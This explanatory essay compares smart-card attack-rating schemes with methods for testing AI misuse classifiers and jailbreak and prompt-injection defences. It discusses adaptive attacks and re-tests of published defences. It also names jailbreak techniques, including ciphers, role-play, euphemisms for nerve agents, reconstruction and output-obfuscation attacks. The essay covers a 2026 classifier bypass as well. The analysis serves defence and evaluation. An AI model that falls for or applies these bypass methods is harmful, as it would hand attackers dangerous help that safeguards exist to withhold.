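Evaluators of smart cards, such as bank cards with chips, have dealt with this problem for longer. A group of chip makers, card vendors, laboratories and certification bodies maintains a shared set of ratings and example attacks. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes the European version as *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025).

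The smart-card method rates an attack in two phases and adds the results. The first phase, identification, covers creating the attack and demonstrating it for the first time. The second, exploitation, covers a different attacker repeating it on another card with a script from the first phase. The split is meant to separate the effort of the first demonstration from the effort needed after, for example, somebody has put the script on the internet. ENISA calls the assumption that attackers share everything a worst case, because rival criminal groups may keep their methods to themselves.

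This method also limits how long the development of a new type of attack counts towards the score. After a date set by the certification body, an evaluator who applies the attack to another card can't award points for the time and expertise the laboratory spent developing it.

Suppose a new laser attack takes an expert more than a month to develop with specialised equipment. Identification then scores 5 for time, 5 for expertise and 3 for equipment. A proficient person can repeat the attack in under a week with the same equipment, so exploitation scores 4, 2 and 4 for the same factors. The total is 23, and under the smart-card bands the card resists Enhanced-Basic attackers. After the cut-off date, only the work of adapting the attack to a new card counts for identification. If that takes a proficient person a few days, identification scores 2, 2 and 3, and the total falls to 17. A card with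 the same weakness now resists only Basic attackers, although the equipment costs as much as before.

ENISA says that the equipment ratings need revision from time to time, typically because computing power increases, tools become cheaper or easier to get, or new technology and new forms of attack produce new tools. The ratings are based mainly on price. Equipment that costs up to €10,000 is standard, equipment that costs up to €200,000 is specialised, and anything more expensive is bespoke. If the price of a workstation falls from €12,000 to €9,000, its total score over the two phases drops from 7 points to 3. That four-point drop is enough to move any attack in the Enhanced-Basic band (21–24) down to Basic. High-end graphics cards, which people also use to run generative models, already count as standard.

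Revisions have been fairly regular but not frequent. A talk at the smart-card conference CARDIS in 2012 referred to version 2.7 of the ratings. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) was version 3.1, and ENISA's 2025 text is based on version 3.2.1. This pace may suit laser workstations, but it is probably too slow for face-swap software. Some updates also have little to do with cheaper attacks. The main changes in 2025 clarified the rules on access to highly confidential information and added a reference to another document. Even after a revision, certificates already in use keep their level until they expire or somebody reassesses the product.

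The smart-card ratings also don't transfer easily to other products. In *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, a presentation for an industry body that sets standards for secure chips, O'Donoghue (2026) complains that evaluators use the ratings in places they were never meant for because there are few alternatives. The ratings concentrate on physical attacks against a card the attacker has. For connected devices, remote attacks usually matter more, and the worst case is an attack that scales to many devices. O'Donoghue also says that the ratings don't really consider attacks with several parts, such as a phone exploit that needed four separate vulnerabilities.

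The same presentation lists agentic AI as a new topic in rating the time an attack takes. If AI agents could cut the search for a flaw from six months to a week, the general Common Criteria score would fall by 16 points, enough to move an attack from High to Basic. In the smart-card table, the identification score would fall by only 4 points. Evaluators using different tables could therefore disagree about whether a product has lost its level, even if they agree about what the agents can do.

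### Jailbreaks and the tools attackers already have

For misuse classifiers, no comparable rating was in common use when Anthropic published a draft in 2026, after restoring Claude Fable 5, which it had withdrawn that June. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale is meant to give developers and governments a consistent way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. It covers jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking, and scores each on four axes:

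- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond scanners, public exploit tools and other resources that are already available.
- Breadth: how many different targets or types of attack it works on. A jailbreak that works for a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization: how little work and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
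- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score.

The sum gives one of five bands, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each band is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the result, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

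Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been substantial. If a jailbreak leads a model to find it today, the gain is zero, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the gain is measured against other available tools, which have changed.

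Cheaper tools therefore seem to have opposite effects on the two kinds of rating. Cheap face-swap software makes a spoof that gets past Tarnwick more dangerous, because more people can use the spoof to reach the same bank accounts. A spoof detector guards something that belongs to the victim, and the victim's money is still worth stealing however much the attacker's other tools improve. Cheap vulnerability scanners, however, make a jailbreak that provides the same service less severe, because a misuse classifier guards a capability, and blocking it achieves less once attackers can get it elsewhere.

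But the difference depends on which tool gets cheaper. If somebody releases a program that finds and applies jailbreaks automatically, the scores for ease of weaponization and discoverability go up, just as a face-swap app makes a spoof more dangerous. A jailbreak's severity can therefore rise as the technique spreads, then fall as ordinary tools begin to offer the capabilities it unlocks.

A lower CJS score also doesn't mean there is less hacking. If every widely available model could find a certain type of flaw, a jailbreak that unlocked this ability would have almost no capability gain, even if attacks using such flaws were more common than ever. The comparison with other tools also creates an awkward incentive, because one company's weak safeguards can make another company's jailbreaks look less severe. Anthropic reasonably argues that once many models can find vulnerabilities, blocking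 this ability mainly hinders the defenders who want to fix them. That argument is much weaker for ransomware, which has little defensive use no matter how many other tools can write it.

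## Attackers who adapt to the detector

A rating of attacker effort starts from an attack that somebody has already found. An attacker can use the detector's responses to guide the search for one. A test with a fixed list of attacks leaves out this search, so it doesn't measure how secure the detector is.

Let s(a) be the share of targets on which attack a succeeds. A fixed test of m attacks measures an average:

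fixed-test result = (s(a₁) + s(a₂) + … + s(aₘ)) ÷ m

Security depends on a maximum:

risk at budget B = the largest s(a) among all the attacks that an attacker with budget B can find

Suppose a laboratory tests an AI model against a fixed set of 100 jailbreaks. Ninety-nine never work and one works on every harmful request. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who finds the working jailbreak succeeds every time. If the laboratory adds another 100 useless jailbreaks to the set, the average falls to 0.5%, although the model is no safer.

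### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to spend a budget is to try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a detector stops 99.5% of attempts, an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts has about a 92% chance of getting past it at least once (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰).

The formula assumes that every target is equally vulnerable and that the attacker learns nothing from failure. If some targets are much harder than others, retries achieve less. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for this by giving each harmful request its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. In each of these three hypothetical cases, a single attempt succeeds on 0.5%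 of requests on average:

| How vulnerability varies | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 0.5% chance | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 92% |
| Beta distribution (α = 0.1, β = 19.9) | 0.5% | 4.1% | 17% | 28% |
| 1% of requests have a 50% chance, the rest none | 0.5% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish these cases. The paper therefore proposes measuring how many attempts an attacker needs to succeed on a given share of requests. For a 90% share, that number is 460 in the first row and roughly 200 billion in the second, and no number is enough in the third. A laboratory can estimate it by fitting a curve to a small number of attempts, but an estimate that far beyond the data is reliable only if the curve still holds there.

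Feedback raises an attacker's chance of success, because the attacker learns from each failure. If the chance per attempt starts at 0.5% and rises by half a percentage point after each failure, the attacker has a 91% chance of succeeding within 30 attempts.

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, measured the effects of retries and feedback separately. They first tested two small language models with one fixed prompt for each of 300 harmful behaviours. Then they let another language model play the attacker, with up to ten attempts per behaviour. One defence, the self-reminder, adds a note about safety to the prompt. Another, spotlighting, marks the user's text as data that the model shouldn't obey. The layered defence combines both and has the model review its own answer before release. The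 figures are the share of behaviours on which the attack succeeded:

| Defence | Qwen, fixed prompt | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed prompt | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Llama, the self-reminder and spotlighting show no real difference on the fixed test, but spotlighting is about twice as easy for an adaptive attacker to defeat.

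For 100 of the behaviours on Qwen, Bayoumi and colleagues also hid the model's replies and told the attacker only that each attempt had failed. Against the layered defence, this attacker succeeded on 41 behaviours, compared with 48 for one that could read the replies and 11 in the fixed test. Most of the increase over the fixed test therefore came from retries, and the difference between 41 and 48 could easily be chance. The attacker that could read the replies was a small model and saw only shortened versions, so a more capable one might learn more from them. If all behaviours had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, an 11% success rate would have grown to 69% in ten attempts. It reached only 41%, so some behaviours were probably much harder than others.

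The attacks were also specific to their target. Bayoumi and colleagues took the attacks that had defeated a defended Qwen and replayed each once against Llama behind the same defence, and only 7% succeeded. A laboratory that tests one product with attacks collected from another may therefore get a reassuring result even if the product is weak.

### Re-tests of published defences

Researchers first ran into this problem with image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image with small, calculated changes that cause a classifier to mislabel it. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten published methods for detecting such images and got past all of them. In 2018, they and Anish Athalye attacked defences that had reported high robustness to fixed attacks, and many failed against attacks tailored to how each one worked. Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more defences in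 2020. The developers of those 13 had already run adaptive tests of their own, as Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoDojo*, but those tests were evidently too weak.

Defences for language models then went through much the same history. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) reports that simple algorithms reliably find adversarial images with little compute, but comparable algorithms for text are slow and less effective. Many developers therefore went back to testing with fixed lists of old attacks, or with generic attack programs given little compute.

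Nasr and colleagues published a re-test of 12 defences in October 2025. Some target jailbreaks, and others target prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. Three of the defences add instructions or markings to the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four are separate detectors, and two look for signs of tampering by using a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

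The researchers used four types of attacker: programs that use the model's internal calculations, programs that learn by reinforcement, programs that search by revising their most promising attempts, and people. For each defence, they picked the type they thought most likely to work. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, succeeded 96% of the time, up from a reported 2%. Attacks on Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, succeeded on every harmful behaviour tested.

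The search program produced the most comparable results. It had up to 800 attempts at each case in a simulated office, and an attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Median attempts to first success | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% |
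| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 0% | 71% |

(The median is for Gemini and leaves out cases that the search never broke.)

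GPT-5 Mini has a perfect score against the fixed attack with every defence, and also with none. Some of the paper's best-known contrasts also depend on the choice of model. The fixed attack succeeded against Spotlighting in 1% of cases when the researchers paired it with MetaSecAlign, a model that was already hard to fool, and in 28% when they paired it with Gemini. The search succeeded in 99% of cases with either model.

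PIGuard held up best of the four detectors, but with no attack under way, it cut the share of tasks Gemini completed from 74% without a defence to 39%. The researchers gave the search each detector's decision and also its confidence score, which an outsider might not have.

More than 500 people competed for cash prizes without knowing which defences they faced. They and the search program attempted 29 of the same scenarios. The program succeeded in 69% of these, while at least one participant succeeded in each. This comparison favours the participants somewhat, since hundreds of them could attempt a scenario while the program had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

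The contest also shows that a defense can have a low average attack success rate and still be beaten. In one scenario, where MELON protected a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, only 0.4% of submissions succeeded. MELON would look excellent in a fixed test at that rate, even though at least one attacker had found a method that worked.

### How large the gap is

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences against a much more limited attacker, a program that revises its attack over six rounds. The program isn't told which defence it faces and receives only the attack's success rate. On GPT-4o-mini, it raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28%, and against another filter, DataFilter, from 12.6% to 33.4%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate against PIGuard rose only from 0% to 4.6%. A few defences, mainly ones that restrict what an agent can do, resisted the attacks well.

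The choice of test cases can account for part of the measured gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports that, averaged over two models, the best adaptive attack had a success rate 15.8 percentage points higher than the best fixed attack. But the fixed attacks were tested on 420 cases, while the adaptive attacks, which take far more resources to run, were tested on only 40, which the researchers chose because the undefended model was vulnerable in them. Some of the 15.8-point difference may therefore reflect easier targets.

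*When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) provides evidence that the gap varies between products. If so, a laboratory can't measure the fixed rate and add the same correction for every product. The paper compares six language models that have had extra skills merged into them. The version based on Gemma-2-9B was the safest in fixed tests, where attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but a stronger attack that draws on a set of prompt templates succeeded 60% of the time. For the version based on Phi-4-mini, the attack success rate was 14% in both tests.

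The gap between adaptive and fixed attacks also exists for the most capable models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes this gap as its clearest result. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported an automated attack that could get past misuse classifiers on leading commercial models.

A detector with a high AUROC can still fail completely against an attacker who adapts to it, because the attacker needs only one input that falls on the safe side of the threshold. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) reports attacks on its own detector that used full knowledge of how it worked. They succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful behaviours with one model and 47 of 50 with another, and the detector flagged none of them. The paper therefore claims only that its detector catches new attacks that don't adapt to it.

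Some failures require no adaptation. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested filters on 100 jailbreak prompts that they gathered from public sources and did not tailor to any defence. One filter looks for statistically odd text, which is a good sign of some machine-made attacks. The prompts were written in ordinary language, and the filter detected nothing in 3,000 trials. This is another case of an untested species of attack. A laboratory could have discovered the failure with a fixed list of prompts, provided that some were in ordinary language.

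Developers still report results against fixed attacks. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) describe a training method that cuts the success rate of prompt injections on one model from 39.5% to 1.0%. They state plainly that they consider attacks chosen independently of the defended model, but a buyer who sees only the 1.0% won't know about this limit. *False Floors* (2026) does not treat a low success rate for fixed attacks as a safety property.

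Most of this evidence comes from software that an attacker can query in seconds. Revising a silicone mask means casting it again, which may take days, and a banking app may reveal only that it rejected the attempt. Physical fakes could therefore degrade spoof detectors less than these figures suggest. Injection attacks remove much of that protection, because the attacker can change a video file as easily as a prompt. Ma and colleagues' program also worked with only a count of successes as feedback.

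### When a search finds nothing

Some defences do well in adaptive tests. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a general-purpose language model to find and delete injected instructions before an agent reads them. With GPT-4.1 in this role, the combined success rate of four fixed attacks fell from 55% to zero. The researchers then ran an automated attack program against the protected agent and kept its five most successful attack templates. These worked in 0.34% of cases, and the defence wrongly flagged 0.7% of clean data.

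The templates worked in 37% of cases when the researchers removed PromptArmor, so the result is evidence that the defence helps. But it comes from one attack program, and the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also passed their developers' adaptive tests.

A test with more kinds of attack can still show little about a defence if those attacks often fail against the unprotected model. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* tests its proposed defence against six adaptive attacks, none of which succeeded in more than 7.5% of cases. On Llama, the average success rate was 3.75%. Without the defence, the same six attacks averaged only 14.2% on Llama, even though the researchers had chosen cases in which the model was vulnerable.

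The best attack that a search finds gives only a lower limit on the risk, because the search may have missed a better one. By contrast, when a detector catches all 150 paper masks in a test, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the risk from similar masks. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust, only fail to prove it broken. In their contest, people found a working attack in all 29 scenarios, while the search program failed in nine.

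How much a failed search should reassure a buyer depends on how often the same search succeeds against something breakable. Suppose that half of all products are truly robust, which is probably generous. If a search breaks 69% of the breakable ones, a product that survives it has a 76% chance of being robust:

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.31) = 0.76

Suppose a detector has a 50% chance of having no exploitable weakness before it is tested. If a search breaks only 14% of detectors that do have one, a failed search raises that chance to just 54%. A laboratory that reports a failed search should therefore report how the same search performed against an undefended system and against a defence with a known weakness.

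### How strong an attacker to assume

Researchers disagree about what resources a tester should give the attacker. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence's design and has plenty of computing power, as is standard in computer security. They want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours shouldn't count as secure, because anyone can rent such a cluster.

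This position is easier to defend when attackers share what they find, because only one person has to do the search and everyone else can use the result. Assumptions about the resources an attack requires also go out of date, as the falling rating of a face swap showed.

Ma and colleagues accept the near-unlimited attacker as a useful stress test, but object that attacks made with a human in the loop are neither reproducible nor scalable. Reproducibility matters for certification because two laboratories testing the same product should reach the same verdict. Ma and colleagues prefer an attacker whom a deployed agent could plausibly face, someone who can post text where the agent will read it and pay for access to a good language model.

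Cost also determines whether many crimes are worthwhile. If a successful spoof earns $2,000 and each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attempt earns $10 on average. A thief who pays $15 per attempt for fakes and stolen identities will lose money on average. That expected loss doesn't deter someone who wants access to a particular bank account for reasons other than profit, or someone who wants to make a weapon.

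Account bans raise the cost of an attack. Suppose a provider closes an account after one failed attempt in five. An attacker who needs 500 attempts then uses up about 100 accounts. At $2 each, this adds $200, which would deter few attackers. If each account requires a verified identity that costs $100 to fake or buy, the ban adds $10,000. How well a ban deters attackers therefore depends on how hard it is to open an account. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines the limits of user-tracking defences when an attacker splits a task among accounts that the provider can't connect.

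Bans also do not affect attempts the provider never sees, such as practice on the attacker's own phone or on a downloaded language model. This works best if the practice system closely resembles the real one. The 7% success rate of the attacks replayed from Qwen to Llama suggests that a loose resemblance may not be enough.

In practice, the two standards are closer than they seem. Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 attempts per case, but the median successful search against Gemini needed only 13 to 46. Most of the defences they broke would also have failed against a fairly patient attacker. The number of attempts matters more for the stronger defences. PIGuard let through at most 1% of the fixed attacks. Attacks got past it in up to 28% of cases with Ma and colleagues' six rounds of revision, and in 49% to 71% with the larger search. The agents and cases differed, so the number of attempts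 explains only part of the increase, but none of these rates alone would describe PIGuard well.

A claim that a product is secure without qualification should be tested against an attacker with almost no limits. For a product that only has to deter ordinary fraud, testing against a limited attacker is more informative, because almost every detector fails the harsher test and a buyer still has to choose between them. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. The certificate would then need to state how many attempts and accounts, how much money and what access to the detector's scores the attacker was allowed, and the tester would have to be free to adapt within those limits. Common Criteria evaluators already work this way when they try to build a golden fake, whereas a FIDO laboratory chooses its species beforehand.

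At least for language models, the computing time needed to test with adaptive attacks is not a good reason to skip the test. Bayoumi and colleagues' attacks took about four minutes per behaviour, and all eight full runs took 165 hours on a consumer graphics card.

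## How misuse classifiers are tested, broken and repaired

Adapting an attack is easiest when the target is a misuse classifier, because anyone with an account can query one from anywhere.

The developer also has an advantage, because the classifier usually runs on its own servers, where it can see every attempt and replace the classifier for all users at once. A fingerprint reader on an office door, by contrast, may run the same software for years. Developers give up this advantage when they release a model's weights, the numbers that define it, for anyone to download. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) notes that users of such a model can disable any monitoring around it and that the developer can't patch their copies.

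Many people have honest reasons to ask for dangerous knowledge, unlike someone who shows a bank a silicone mask of one of its customers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Another example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that came out of work on the toxic components of snake venom.

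A spoof succeeds once the system accepts it, but a jailbreaker who gets past the classifier still needs the model's answer to be correct and detailed enough to use.

### Where the threshold goes

In the simplest arrangement, one classifier reads the user's request and another reads the model's answer. Each scores how likely the text is to be harmful, and the system stops the exchange if either score passes a threshold. With Claude Fable 5, the system then hands the request to a less capable model, so after a false positive the user usually gets a weaker answer rather than none.

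Anthropic classifies hacking-related requests as harmless, probably harmless, ambiguous or harmful. Searching code for vulnerabilities counts as ambiguous because defenders do it too, and building a chain of exploits counts as harmful. The probably harmless requests that the company blocks are its safety margin.

The margin limits what a weak jailbreak can achieve. A jailbreak makes a request look safer to the classifier than it is. If it lowers the score only a little, the classifier will miss only requests that were just over the threshold, which are probably harmless anyway. Getting help with a chain of exploits requires a much larger drop in the score.

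The cost of the margin depends on how rare misuse is. Suppose that one exchange in 10,000 is an attempt at misuse and that the classifier catches 95% of these. In a million exchanges it stops 95 attempts and misses five. If it also blocks 0.38% of harmless exchanges, it blocks about 3,800 of them, and only one blocked exchange in 41 is real misuse. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, it blocks 500 harmless exchanges, and about one blocked exchange in six is real. (The misuse rate is invented, but the two false positive rates are close to those that Anthropic has reported for two generations of its classifiers.)

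### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first of these generations. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about which content to allow, such as recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic had its model Claude write many requests and answers based on the rules, translate them into other languages and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic then trained one classifier for inputs and another for outputs on this data. Generative models therefore also help defenders, who can produce attacks for training as easily as attackers can produce real ones.

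Anthropic tested the method in three ways:

| Test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty, over two months | 183 active participants, more than 3,000 hours, ten forbidden questions | No universal jailbreak |
| Automated test | 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts | Success rate of 86% without classifiers, 4.4% with them |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | 339 participants who passed at least one question, about 3,700 hours, eight questions on chemical weapons | Four people passed all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak |

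In the bug bounty, a jailbreak counted only if it got detailed answers to all ten questions, so one that worked on nine would not have changed the headline result. The participants attacked a prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then built a less strict version and ran the automated test on that version. On a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, it refused 0.38 percentage points more than Claude did without classifiers. That is about 19 conversations, too few to be statistically significant. No single version both withstood 3,000 hours of attack and added almost no refusals, so it would be a mistake to combine the two results, as it would be to combine the two certificates for the iBar iris scanner.

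With 10,000 prompts, the 4.4% has a margin of error of about 0.4 points either way, if each prompt counts as an independent trial. That margin applies only to the mixture of prompts tested. The mixture included prompts designed to get round classifiers, but it was still a fixed attack set. Anthropic had also trained the classifiers on generated prompts in the style of known jailbreaks, so the test set probably resembled the training set more than a determined attacker's prompts would.

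Participants in the public challenge could adapt their attacks. No one passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Their methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of chemicals with harmless words, such as "water" for the nerve agent soman. Anthropic counted one of the four jailbreaks as universal and another as borderline, because its author had to feed the model parts of the last answer.

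Anthropic gives two reasons why the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker could find out only by following the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when in normal use it could have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them and fixed the weaknesses. Both points are fair, but a real attacker doesn't have to finish within a week.

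The grader was also an AI model, which compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic later found that a corrected run would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. That error is small, but a laboratory that tests spoof detectors doesn't have to make this kind of judgement, because the system either accepts the mask or rejects it.

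The challenge produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, 3,000 hours would produce none about 44% of the time (e^(−3000/3700)). Finding none in the bug bounty is therefore quite compatible with finding one in the challenge, even before allowing for the different questions and versions.

### The successor

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from January 2026, begins with two weaknesses that further tests had exposed. In a reconstruction attack, the user hides pieces of a harmful request in harmless material, such as the functions of a computer program, and asks the model to assemble and answer it. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling the reagents "food flavorings", so that a classifier checking only the answer receives text that appears to be about cooking.

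Anthropic's remedy was a classifier that reads each answer together with the request. This more than halved successful attacks by human testers but needed 50% more computing power. To reduce the computing power needed, Anthropic first screens every exchange with a linear probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the model produces internally while it writes. The probe passes only suspicious exchanges to the classifier. If it passes on 2% of exchanges, the classifier does a fiftieth of the work it would do if it read them all.

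A two-stage system can miss an attack at either stage:

detection rate = (share of attacks that the probe flags) × (share of flagged attacks that the second stage blocks)

An attack that fools the probe never reaches the better classifier. If the two stages detected 98% and 97% of the attacks they received, to use invented rates, the system would detect about 95% overall. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activity is harder to manipulate than its wording. That seems plausible, but attackers have only started trying to manipulate that activity.

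In one month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new system refused 0.05% of harmless requests. Anthropic says the system adds about 1% to the computation required, down from 23.7%. In more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

The refusal rate is the stronger of these results because it comes from real users and many requests. The share of harmful requests the classifier misses can't be measured from traffic, since nobody counts the ones that pass unnoticed. The 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak are weaker evidence than they seem. If universal jailbreaks had still turned up at the rate of the 2025 challenge, 1,700 hours would have produced none about 63% of the time. By the rule of three, finding none is compatible at 95% confidence with a rate as high as one universal jailbreak per 570 hours or so of similar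 effort. The best evidence of improvement is the direct comparison, in which reading both sides of the exchange cut successful attacks by more than half.

Anthropic also measured how jailbreaks affect the quality of a model's answers. On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, the model's score fell from 74% to as low as 32% with some jailbreaks. Guessing would score 25%, because each question has four options, so an attacker using one of those jailbreaks would get little useful help with chemistry. Other jailbreaks did less damage, and Anthropic expects that attackers can find methods that preserve more of the model's ability. The UK AI Security Institute has already found some. With the universal jailbreaks in its tests, answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

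### Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. In the month before the release, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on Fable's safeguards, and it set a wider safety margin than in any earlier launch. Quartz (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other outside groups had spent thousands of hours on the models without finding a universal jailbreak. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours did not find one either.

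Anthropic also said that the system switched to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions. As The Hacker News points out, this figure includes justified blocks, so it is a ceiling on disruption and not a false positive rate. It isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% for the earlier classifiers, because the units differ and Fable's classifiers covered far more subjects. If each session has 20 exchanges, a 0.25% chance of a block at each exchange is enough to interrupt 4.9% of sessions.

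Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report, and on 12 June, three days after the release, it put both models under export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone.

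The pre-launch finding was still true that day, since nobody had reported a universal jailbreak. But it did not cover narrow jailbreaks, and one of those was enough to take the product off the market.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks examining the report with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the behaviour Amazon had described. Government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious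 activity. Lutnick kept the power to bring the restrictions back.

### How serious was the bypass?

The government acted on national security grounds. Bove reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) that officials feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models to bypass the safeguards against malicious use.

Anthropic considers the bypass minor. It tested other models on the same vulnerabilities and found that many less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify them. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concludes that the technique unlocked only requests within the safety margin, which involve routine defensive work. Its draft severity scale, published later, places jailbreaks that provide no capability gain in the lowest band.

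This comparison is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because the same prompts might also have worked on a harder flaw that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such capability, but it had a commercial interest in that conclusion. The government researchers' favourable verdict is public only in Anthropic's words. Neither Bove nor Sobhan reports a technical counterargument from the government.

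The government's decision is easier to defend as a response to uncertainty. On 12 June the model had been out for three days, and it takes time to find out whether a bypass is narrow. Someone who believed that Fable 5 could help to attack a power grid might reasonably have wanted it offline until the tests were done, even if they later accepted that the bypass was minor. Whether it was worth cutting off every user for nearly three weeks depends on how likely a broader bypass seemed at the time.

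### What "over 99%" certifies

The new classifier's block rate of over 99% applies only to the specific technique in Amazon's report:

| What an attacker tries next | Does the figure cover it? |
|---|---|
| The prompts from Amazon's report | Yes |
| The same technique in new words | Only if Anthropic's test cases included such rewordings |
| Another technique for the same behaviour | No, though the classifier targets the behaviour and may well catch it |
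| The same technique for another kind of harmful task | No |

Anthropic doesn't give the number of cases. It would need about 300 independent trials with no failures, or about 470 with one failure, to support a block rate above 99% with 95% confidence. A few hundred rewordings of one prompt by the same language model wouldn't be independent trials, for much the same reason that ten presentations of one mask aren't.

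A 1% acceptance rate in a spoof detector would give attackers reason to keep trying. The attacks that this misuse classifier misses may matter less. Anthropic says the model's answers in those cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. If so, the rate of usable answers is lower than the rate of missed blocks, and a certificate for a misuse classifier ought to report both. Measuring the rate of usable answers requires someone with the skill to judge whether an answer would work, which makes the test slower and more expensive than counting blocks.

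The figure also doesn't include the extra false positives the repair caused on ordinary coding, which Anthropic doesn't quantify. This matters because a classifier that blocked every request to debug code would also block Amazon's technique over 99% of the time.

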